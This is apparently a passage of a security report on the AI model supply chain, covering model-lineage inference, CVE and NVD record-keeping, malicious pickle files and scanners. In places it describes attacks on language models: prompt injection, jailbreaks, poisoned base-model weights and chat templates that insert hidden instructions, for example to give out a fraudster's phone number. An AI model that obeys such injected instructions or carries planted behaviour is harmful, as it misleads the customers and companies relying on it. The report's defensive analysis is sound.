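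Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover direction without access to the weights. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, relies on log-likelihoods. The tester supplies a question x together with a fixed answer y, and the model returns the probability it would have given each token of that answer. The average log-likelihood for model m is

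`S_m(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log p_m(y_i | x, y_1 ... y_(i−1))`

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The value is zero if the model was certain of every token and more negative the less likely the answer was. An API that reports probabilities only for text the model itself wrote is therefore not enough.

Fine-tuning on a task raises the log-likelihood of that task's training examples, and a child inherits most of this improvement. For each task τ, TRACE-Edge measures how much better model m fits the examples than a possible parent f:

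`δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)] over the examples for task τ`

Ogawa and colleagues call this the deviation. Swapping the two models reverses its sign, and this asymmetry reveals the direction of descent. From parent to child, the deviation should be clearly positive for the one task the child just learned and close to zero for the others. From child to parent, it should be clearly negative for that task. From grandparent to grandchild, it should be positive for two tasks. Between models on different branches, it should be positive for some tasks and negative for others.

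The score for each possible arrow rewards a single gain and penalises everything else:

`score(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)`

Here δ₁ is the largest deviation, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the smallest.

### A worked example

Imagine that a developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model on summaries, giving model A, and another copy on translation, giving model B. Someone then fine-tunes one of these on replies to complaints, giving model M, and doesn't record which. The average log-likelihoods might be:

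| Model | Summaries | Translation | Complaint replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| B | −1.9 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| M | −1.3 | −2.1 | −1.0 |

Subtracting the rows gives the deviations, and the deviations give the scores:

| Possible arrow | Summaries | Translation | Complaint replies | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is the parent of M | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.5 | 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
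| B is the parent of M | +0.6 | −1.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
| M is the parent of A | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.5 | 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 |

M shows the same gain on complaint replies over both candidates. But if B were the parent, M would also have to have improved at summaries and lost most of its translation skill while training on complaints. A is the better explanation, and the negative score in the last row rules out the reverse.

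For a larger group, TRACE-Edge scores every ordered pair and uses the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score. The tester must specify the root model.

### How well TRACE-Edge works

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks. Twenty had seven models and five had nine. They measured parent-match accuracy, the share of models for which a method identified the right parent. A random guess would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. They ran each method with the models' training examples, and again with unseen examples of the same kind.

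| Method | Training examples | Held-out examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Tree built from how often outputs agree | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

TRACE-Set is a simpler method related to TRACE-Edge. For each model, it lists the tasks on which the model clearly beats the root, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It did better with training examples, but it needs a threshold for what counts as clearly beating the root, which the researchers set using other trees whose structure they knew.

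With held-out examples, TRACE-Edge did only slightly better than the tree built from outputs, and results varied widely between trees. For the largest base model, TRACE-Edge's accuracy was 0.233, worse than always naming the root. The traces of earlier fine-tuning had mostly faded. The deviation had the right sign for 22 of 24 inherited tasks with training examples, but for only 46% with held-out examples. The method seems to detect familiarity with particular examples more than skill at a task.

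This limits who can use the method. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model has the training examples and can check the result, but someone who downloads a stranger's model usually has neither the examples nor a full description of them. Comparing weights is a better option when they are available. Ogawa and colleagues did this on the same trees and recovered every link, though not its direction, which upload dates can often supply for models on a hub.

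### The assumptions behind the trees

TRACE-Edge assumes that the tester knows every task used in the tree. The classifier's card mentions only "support messages", which is too vague to choose examples from. It also assumes that each fine-tuning step teaches a single task. If a publisher trains a child on summaries and translation in one step, the child shows two gains over its true parent, which is the pattern TRACE-Edge associates with a grandparent.

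The algorithm also assumes that no model is missing from the tree, but developers keep intermediate versions private and publishers delete models. In their atlas study, Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models named as parents on Hugging Face had disappeared. If the true parent is missing, the algorithm assigns another model as the parent, because every model except the root must have one, and the resulting tree shows no sign of the gap.

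A merged model has more than one parent, but a tree can show at most one of them, so a search for descendants of another parent would miss the merged model. MoTHer has the same restriction, although in a small extra experiment, comparing weights identified both parents of every merged model when there were only three possible parents.

Ogawa and colleagues also tested TRACE-Edge only on small trees, whereas the atlas study counted 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family alone. Scoring that many would be feasible because each model needs to process the examples only once. But each model would have thousands of possible parents, many almost identical, and it is hard to tell from the results on small trees how often TRACE-Edge would choose the right one.

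### When the publisher wants to hide the parent

A publisher may want to conceal a model's parent to avoid the parent's licence terms or because the parent has a bad reputation, but most of these methods assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate evasion, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher who knew which public questions Stemma uses could train a model to answer them differently.

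Somebody can also disguise a model's weights by rearranging them in a way that leaves its answers unchanged, which defeats Zhu and colleagues' basic test. Their second test, designed to withstand this, still recognised a related model after they had replaced and retrained any one of 32 parts of it. The second test does not guarantee exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs of models its p-values behaved much as exact ones would.

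*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a tougher trial of another fingerprinting method. The attacker knew exactly how the method worked and trained the model to evade it, while the owner kept the test inputs secret. The method still identified the parent model. The result is encouraging, but the trial covered two base models and one style of fine-tuning.

A clear match is therefore much more informative than no match. A negative result should not reassure the company if it suspects that a publisher is hiding something.

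### Whether any method works across a whole hub

Nobody has yet shown that a method can recover the lineage of a whole hub. The atlas study came closest, testing methods on three real model families from Hugging Face, using links that publishers had documented.

| Family | MoTHer | Atlas method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.5% | 85.1% |

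On real model families, MoTHer's accuracy was far below the 79–100% it reached on its developers' own models. Real families contain exact copies, quantised versions, merges and long series of saved training stages, all of which cause errors in a method based mainly on weight distance. The atlas method also starts from weight distance but adds rules based on how people use the hub. It assumes that a parent was uploaded before its child, that nobody builds on a copy or a quantised version, and that a merged model's card names its parents correctly. Without the rule about quantised models, its accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%.

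These rules suit a cooperative hub. The atlas method is most needed for undocumented models, but its accuracy on them is unknown because there are no recorded answers to check against. Errors also build up along a chain. If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a three-link chain is entirely right only about half the time.

Searching the whole hub for one bad model's descendants would also produce many false matches, about 10,000 for every million unrelated models tested at Stemma's 1% false alarm rate. The tests are much more useful for a short list of suspect models, such as the handful that a company runs.

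The company should label each inferred "derived from" arrow in its dependency graph with the method, score and date of the test. When a warning arrives, the company should follow these arrows as well as the declared ones, since a false match leads only to an extra check. It should not delete a declared arrow merely because a test found no match.

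## How flaws are recorded, and why models fit the system badly

With a dependency graph, the company can find every system that a bad part reaches. But somebody first has to discover the flaw and publish it in a form that other people's tools can read. For ordinary software, this happens mostly through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which the US government funds and the non-profit MITRE runs. A CVE record is a public entry that gives a known vulnerability a unique identifier, such as CVE-2026-42208 for the database flaw in LiteLLM. Few records describe a defect in a model itself, and security specialists disagree about whether there should be more.

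### From a report to a public record

| Stage | Who does it | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | A researcher or user, who tells the supplier | Evidence of the flaw |
| Assignment | A CVE Numbering Authority, often the supplier | A decision that the flaw is a vulnerability, and an identifier |
| CVE record | The same authority | An affected product, the type of weakness, a description and a public reference |
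| Enrichment | Mainly analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database | Severity score, standard product names and affected versions |
| Open-source advisory | GitHub and other open-source groups | The package's name in its registry and the exact range of affected versions |

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI, so someone who finds a backdoor in a model often cannot tell whether the vendor would treat it as a security problem.

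A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, such as its own products. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). GitHub, which assigns identifiers for many open-source projects, is among the busiest. It had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by the time Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported on the growing number of vulnerability reports.

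The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier, so a supplier cannot keep a public flaw out of the register by ignoring the request.

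The CNA then writes the record, which must include at least one product that is or may be affected. Listing the fixed versions is recommended but not required. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, copies each new record within about an hour (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Analysts then enrich the record by adding severity scores, affected versions and the CPE names that many scanners search for.

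Open-source advisory databases do a similar job for packages. GitHub's staff review advisories and match them to packages, and GitHub can then alert projects that use an affected version. OSV, a database that Google launched, collects advisories from GitHub, the Python community and many other sources in one format. Reduced to the essentials, an OSV entry for the LiteLLM flaw takes this form:

```json
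{
  "aliases": ["CVE-2026-42208"],
  "affected": [{
    "package": { "ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "litellm" },
    "ranges": [{
      "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
      "events": [
        { "introduced": "1.81.16" },
        { "fixed": "1.83.7" }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The registry and package name match those in the PURL, so a program can compare this entry with the company's inventory without guessing. It looks up `litellm` and reports a match if the installed version falls in the range. For Python packages, this usually works better than searching for a CPE name. For commercial products, the company still depends heavily on the NVD and the suppliers' own notices.

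### What the NVD stopped doing in April 2026

NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE record, but it fell behind in early 2024 and never cleared the backlog. Submissions were 263% higher in 2025 than in 2020, and NIST (2026) reports that they rose by nearly another third in the first quarter of 2026. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. That was still too few to keep up with the 48,171 records the CVE Program gained that year, according to a count in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

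On 15 April 2026, NIST began giving priority to three classes:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it

The NVD still lists all other new records, but as "lowest priority", with no enrichment scheduled. NIST also moved the unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It may return to them if it has the resources, and anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score to records that already have one from a CNA.

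This affects scanners that rely on CPE names more than the change in labels suggests. Suppose a CNA publishes a flaw in the company's agent framework and the NVD never adds a CPE name. The scanner searches for the framework's CPE name, finds no record and shows no flaws, just as it would for a component that has none. The company's list of open flaws could get shorter after April even if its security hasn't improved. An expert quoted by Security Magazine expects a significant impact on tools hardcoded to base their results on NVD data.

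A scanner can instead compare the names that CNAs write themselves, but organisations often write the same product's name differently. At a July forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described the resulting false matches, which staff must sort out by hand. Olandt suggested recording a PURL for each upstream component in the SBOM and searching for that PURL directly.

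Most AI libraries probably fall outside the critical software class. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the class's categories, which include operating systems, web browsers, login and access systems, network security and backup software, and none is for machine learning. A library can qualify only if software in one of the listed categories contains it and needs it to work.

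The kitchen-appliance company's machine-learning framework, agent framework and evaluation tool fit none of these categories. The gateway library comes slightly closer because it stores keys, but the credentials category is meant for systems that manage identities and access. The inference server comes as a container image, but "container environments" most naturally means the software that runs containers, not everything inside them.

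A flaw in any of these parts would still get priority if CISA listed it as exploited, or if NIST counted the part as software that the federal government uses. The government exception could cover the best-known frameworks. A small agent framework is less likely to qualify, so its users may have to wait for its flaws to get priority until someone attacks it.

Other organisations can do some of the missing work. CISA runs its own enrichment project, Vulnrichment, and plans to let more organisations add information to records that a CNA has published. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a pilot that would let a supplier such as Microsoft add a statement to an outside component's record about how the flaw affects the supplier's own products. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that NIST asked in August 2026 for advice on modernising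 the NVD, including whether the current identifiers and product names are good enough for an AI-driven environment. For now, the company should ask its scanner's supplier which sources the scanner searches besides the NVD. If the scanner searches only the NVD, the company needs a second tool that searches OSV.

### Whether a model can have a CVE record

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's weights almost never meet this definition. An attacker may copy a model by sending it thousands of questions, recover pieces of its training data, or use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its restrictions. In each case the model is calculating its outputs as it was trained to. The fault lies with an application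 that gave the attacker unlimited access or failed to check the model's inputs and outputs.

NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands correctly, so the flaw is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA also asks whether an identifier would help users of one model. If every model is vulnerable to the same kind of attack, a separate record for each would add entries to the register without giving anyone a way to fix the problem.

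The comparison works well for some attacks, such as copying a model, because the application can limit how many questions a user asks. It is weaker for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or message control a model's behaviour. A developer can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's text separate from the database command, but a language model takes in instructions and documents as one stream of text, so the application can only make prompt injection harder. Customers would want to know if one model resists an attack that works on another, and only the model's developer can change the weights.

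NVIDIA's point about general attacks also needs some qualification. SQL injection is a general kind of attack too, yet each affected program gets its own CVE record because each needs its own repair. A model is harder to handle because it may have no repair that anyone can verify. Even so, under the CNA rules, CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

People who want identifiers for model flaws worry that defects go unrecorded without them. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, argues that without a common identifier, vendors report AI flaws inconsistently and customers fix them unevenly. Keller works for a company that sells vulnerability management, but some independent evidence supports the concern. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE identifier.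 The actual gap is smaller than this suggests, because a discussion may be a question, a repeat report or a mistake. Still, developers were clearly discussing many problems that someone watching only the CVE list would miss.

Some critics doubt that the existing system can be extended to cover models. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. An attack that succeeds once in twenty attempts, and once in fifty after an update, does not fit a record that sorts versions into affected and fixed. *Position* (2024) calls adapting existing processes to AI security "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. This is too sweeping, because the present system handles flaws in AI software well enough, but the objection is stronger for behaviour that comes from the weights.

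### The rules and how AI companies apply them

Under the CNA rules, a CNA may not refuse to assign an identifier solely because the technology is AI. If it cannot decide whether to assign one after a reasonable effort, it should err on the side of doing so. But it should not normally count the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability. The rules do not mention jailbreaks, but a CNA could reasonably treat a model's training to refuse harmful requests as such a defence.

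The CVE Program has been working on clearer guidance. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for January record that its AI Working Group was drafting a position on AI-related identifiers. By October, according to that month's minutes (2025), the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering problems such as unsafe deserialisation and prompt injection. The group took a view close to NVIDIA's, that most issues arise in applications. The board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. No final version seems to have appeared since, so CNAs have to use their own judgement.

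OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy shows how narrow that judgement can be. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unwanted model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

Treating servers differently makes some sense, because OpenAI can repair a server for everyone at once, whereas users have to update distributed software themselves. But if a server flaw exposed customers' messages before the repair, those customers may also need to act. The CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so OpenAI could record such flaws. If the provider of the support assistant's hosted model has a similar policy, the company can conclude very little from the absence of CVE records for that model.

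AI companies are also starting to find flaws in other people's software in large numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* offers to let leading AI developers act as CNAs for these flaws for an initial six months. A participant must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate the finding and, when feasible, propose a fix. If the affected supplier is itself a CNA, the AI developer must leave it to that supplier to assign the identifier. Otherwise, the developer may assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

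The pilot should lead to more usable records for open-source AI libraries, many of which have no CNA of their own. Participants are also asked not to assign identifiers to flaws that untrusted users could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. But the pilot doesn't help with models, because the ordinary definition of a vulnerability still applies.

### A flaw in the loader

Suppose the company's machine-learning framework has a safe loading mode that should read only numbers, and a researcher makes a file that runs code even in that mode. The CVE system suits this case because the framework is a product with numbered versions, its developers can patch it, and a scanner can match the affected versions to the inventory. NVIDIA and its critics would both assign the CVE identifier to the framework.

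Whether a loader counts as vulnerable is less clear if it runs code by design and its manual contains a warning, as with pickle. CNAs should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but they may decline to do so if the default is widely known and consistently well documented. Two CNAs could therefore reach different conclusions about similar frameworks.

Even if the framework gets no record, a program that uses it carelessly may get one. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product, and that other product can be used securely, CNAs must assign an identifier to each known vulnerable product. An inference server that loads strangers' files in the unsafe mode could therefore have its own CVE record. The company has to watch for records about both the framework and every program that loads its models.

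### A malicious model file

Suppose the pickle file of the small classifier, ticket-tone, contains code that steals passwords. A CNA must not count "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability, but it may count a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. The model could qualify if an attacker took over mkessler's account and replaced a harmless file with this one, but probably not if mkessler had included the malicious code from the start, even though the file would do the same damage.

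NVIDIA would assign any identifier to the framework that ran the code. But if that framework's manual warns about pickle, a CNA may decide that the framework has no vulnerability either. Then neither the file nor the framework gets a CVE record, and a company that checks only those records gets no warning.

OSV already partly solves this problem for packages through its public collection of reports on malicious packages. Each report gives the package's name and usually the affected versions, whether or not anyone has assigned a CVE identifier. The nearest equivalents for models are the databases of flagged models that scanner companies keep.

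It is also unclear who would write a CVE record for ticket-tone. An anonymous individual on a hub is unlikely to be a CNA, so the request may go to a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA covers. At the July forum, CISA's Daniel Larson said that these CNAs already have growing queues and often struggle to work out who is responsible for an abandoned project.

### A poisoned base model

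Finally, suppose researchers prove that someone planted the fraudster's telephone number in the base model behind the assistant's chat model. NVIDIA accepts deliberate poisoning as the one case where a model might deserve a CVE record, because the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact". It adds that checking where data and models came from is often a better remedy. The CNA rules also allow a record in this case, since someone has modified a product to make it malicious.

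Deciding what to put in the record is harder. The CNA can name the base model and, ideally, the commits that contain the poisoned weights, but there may be no fixed version to list. Popular base models also have thousands of derivatives, which may or may not have kept the behaviour.

When several products share vulnerable code, a CNA must give them one identifier, but the rules do not settle whether model weights count as code. If they do, a single record could cover the base model and every derivative. But a CNA that is unsure whether the products share the code should assign different identifiers, which would be unworkable for a large family of models with poorly recorded lineage.

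The format does offer one useful label, "unknown", which a CNA can give a product and may leave in place indefinitely if it suspects the product is affected but nobody has investigated. The label fits most derivatives of a poisoned model well, but somebody would still have to find and list them.

The record would probably name only the base model, and an ordinary scanner would not match that record to the company's quantised copy. The company should therefore search for records about its models and each of their ancestors.

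### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how much of the CVE list concerns AI. The study covered about 128,000 records published from 2021 to 2025. Because that was far too many to read by hand, Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort them into three groups. The system uses an actor-critic pattern, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticises it.

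| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in the software around AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI: attacks directed at the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

The system then matched the adversarial group to NIST's list of attacks on machine learning. Records of this kind became more common from 2024, but some of the listed attack types remained underrepresented.

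About two thirds of the AI-related records describe ordinary software flaws. CNAs decide which problems get a record, and if they turn away defects in models, the list will contain few of them however common they are. The two-thirds figure may therefore not show that the weaknesses are mostly in the code around the models, as NVIDIA's supporters might argue. Maugeri recommends adding sources beyond public CVE records.

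The totals also depend heavily on what counts as AI-related. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in the whole study period. Part of the difference may be real growth, but the 34.6% rise that Girnus and colleagues report over 2024 is too small to explain most of it. Neither figure is a good basis for judging whether AI software is safer than other software.

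### Registers for models

Several groups have built or proposed registers for the flaws that CVE records leave out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), from the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts submissions and gives each vulnerability an identifier and a short description. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 for 2022 and 27 for 2023. AVID focuses on flaws that arise during development and does not currently cover deployment. Its shared vocabulary for AI risks is useful to auditors, but it has so few entries that a search with no results gives little reassurance.

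*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a database that works with AIBOMs. This is sensible because the same identifiers could appear in a flaw report and in a customer's inventory. It would also put more pressure on model publishers to fill in their AIBOMs properly.

Three things would make a register of model flaws much more useful to a company like the one in the example.

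The most basic requirement for an entry is a stable identifier for the affected model. A report identifier, such as AVID's, lets people discuss the flaw but does not show which files contain it. The entry should give the repository's PURL with a commit hash, and the hash of each affected file.

A register entry also needs something like a version range. OSV's format can express a range of Git commits, so a register could record the commit that introduced a bad file and the one that replaced it. This would work within one repository, but to cover derivatives in other repositories, the entry would need links to their lineage and a status of "unknown" for those that nobody has tested.

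Somebody then has to notify the users, because publishing an entry does little for a company that downloaded the model a year ago and never looked at its page again. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports the idea of coordination centres that send out reports of AI flaws by subscription. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the tag "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model. A customer could do the same for each model it runs, although a tag as broad as "Llama 3.3" would not show whether the customer's quantised copy had the problem.

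Until such a service exists, the company has to check several places. For the main parts of the support assistant, the list might look like this:

| Part | Where a warning is likely to appear | What to search for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway library and machine-learning framework | OSV and GitHub advisories | PURL and installed version |
| Inference server | The project's own advisories, OSV and the NVD | Image version and the packages inside it |
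| Small classifier | Its hub page and databases of flagged models | Account, model name, commit and file hash |
| Quantised chat model | The hub pages of the copy and the base model, and the developer's security page | Both PURLs and all known ancestors |
| Hosted model | The provider's notices and status page | The exact model version that the company requests |

A program can run the searches for the first two rows every night. For the models, a person still has to do much of the work by reading discussion pages and notices, so the company should name someone to do it and record the date of each check in the inventory.

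## Scanning model files, and how far flagged models spread

A warning about the company's small classifier would most likely come from a database of flagged models, meaning published models that a scanner or advisory service has marked as unsafe. How seriously the company should take a flag depends on what a model file can do to the computer that loads it and how well scanners detect the danger.

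### How a downloaded model can cause harm

The classifier, ticket-tone, is a pickle file, a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows to rebuild the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that matter for security into three types. Import instructions fetch a function or other object from the Python code on the user's computer, invocation instructions run a function with inputs from the file, and alteration instructions change an existing object. Harmless models use all three to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to fetch a function that runs operating-system commands and run it with a command they choose.

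Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, has by default used a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, which accepts only arrays of numbers and a few basic types. But restricted loaders sometimes reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite PickleBall, a research loader that permits only approved functions. It failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models.

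A model's repository can also contain Python files. Publishers add them when a model has a design that the Transformers library cannot build by itself. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. With that setting on, the publisher's code can run before the library reads any weights, whatever their format.

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, for instance by marking where the customer's message starts. In GGUF, the usual format for quantised chat models, the template is stored inside the model file. The common GGUF runtimes run it in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but it can still add text that the user never sees and that the model may treat as an instruction. A malicious template could make the support assistant give out a fraudster's telephone number, just as poisoned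 weights could. Templates are easier to check than weights because a person can read them.

| Where the danger sits | When it takes effect | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in a pickle file | When a program loads the file | A restricted loader, or a format that holds only numbers |
| Python files in the repository | When a program loads the model with the trust setting on | Leaving the setting off, or reading the code first |
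| Chat template | Each time the runtime prepares a message | Reading the template, or supplying one's own |
| Behaviour learned by the weights | When the input contains the trigger | Testing, which may miss it |

### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors files hold arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions for the loader to run. The loader also rejects a file if the arrays and description do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program.

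Saving ticket-tone's weights as safetensors would not make the rest of its repository safe. Python files can sit next to the weights, and the trust setting still lets them run. Chat templates for safetensors models are in a separate file, but they can do the same things as those in GGUF files. The format also preserves any behaviour somebody trained into the weights.

A program that loads a file of weights still needs code that describes how to calculate with them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that weights-only formats therefore require users to trust that code instead of the file. This works well if the code comes from a well-known library, but users who copy it from the model's publisher are little safer than before.

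The machine-learning framework Keras and the model-saving library Skops each have a file format meant to store the complete model safely. Both formats describe the model's structure in JSON, a plain text format for data. The loader has to turn this description into working Python objects, so a flaw in its checks can let a model file run arbitrary code. Digregorio and colleagues found six such flaws, three in each project. All six received CVE identifiers, and the developers released fixes.

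One flaw was that Keras's loader silently ignored "safe mode" for an older file format. Google's security team first declined to fix this and told the researchers that it would not treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format. Their fix was worthwhile, but the security team's caution is also justified, because researchers had already bypassed safe mode twice.

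### What scanners check

A scanner examines a model file without loading it. Most scanners check the functions that a pickle file imports against a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless pickle files and a collection of attack files.

| Scanner | Main method | Files it managed to scan | False alarms on harmless files |
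| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 98.3% | 99.6% |

False alarms are common because a function's name does not show what the file will do with it. Some YOLO models need `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but an attacker might also use it as a step towards something worse. A scanner will flag the harmless models if it forbids `getattr` and may miss an attack if it doesn't.

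These rates may exaggerate the problem for ordinary models. Of the 706 harmless files, Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". All three scanners flagged all 21. By Qin and colleagues' assessment, every "unsafe" label among these recent, popular pickle files was a false alarm.

A scanner may miss an attack because its list of forbidden functions is incomplete, because it doesn't support the file's format, or because it looks for the instructions in a different place from the framework that later loads the file. Researchers have evaded scanners in published work, and all three tools failed to scan one set of attack files from an earlier study.

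DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, traces the instructions in an imitation of Python's interpreter that never carries out the dangerous ones. It records what each imported function would receive and how the file would use it. A second component then checks whether the steps that matter for security fit the normal rebuilding of a model. The report includes this evidence so that the user can check the verdict.

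On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious one in three separate runs and raised false alarms on an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner. The formula is

`F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)`

where "caught" is the number of malicious models that the scanner flagged. A score of 1 means no errors. DITTO's developers assembled the benchmark themselves and included a type of attack that they had discovered, so an independent test might give a lower score.

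When malicious files are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.7% can make most alerts false. At that rate, DITTO would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories. If ten of the files were malicious and DITTO caught them all, only about one alert in eight would be genuine. A team could still review those 77 alerts by hand, but PickleScan's rate of 25.4% would produce more than 2,400.

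### What a label on the hub means

Digregorio and colleagues found that, of five major hubs, only Hugging Face had documented scanning for dangerous models. The other four were Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Hugging Face combines PickleScan and ClamAV, a general antivirus program, with scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and shows the most severe verdict as the file's final label.

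With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of their six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with and without a Lambda layer, which lets a publisher include a custom Python function.

| Uploaded files | Final label |
| --- | --- |
| Three demonstrations | Unsafe |
| Two demonstrations, both in the Skops format | Safe |
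| One demonstration | None, because a scan never finished |
| Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Keras models without a Lambda layer | Safe |

When the most severe verdict decides a file's label, one scanner can catch what the others miss. The only scanner that caught one of the demonstrations was Protect AI's, and its verdict was enough to mark the file as unsafe. But one scanner's mistake can also decide the label, which is how the harmless Lambda layers became "unsafe".

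The two "safe" labels on Skops files are more worrying, because none of the scanners supported the format. One returned "not a model" and another "no issue", and Hugging Face turned these results into a "safe" label. "Not scanned" would have been more accurate. A company should check which scanners support a file's format before relying on its "safe" label.

Users seem to take comfort from scanning. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 practitioners felt more comfortable loading models from hubs that scan them. The names of settings mattered too. When the researchers showed the same Keras code with safe mode on instead of off, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of practitioners worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the shift is large.

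### Five malicious GGUF models

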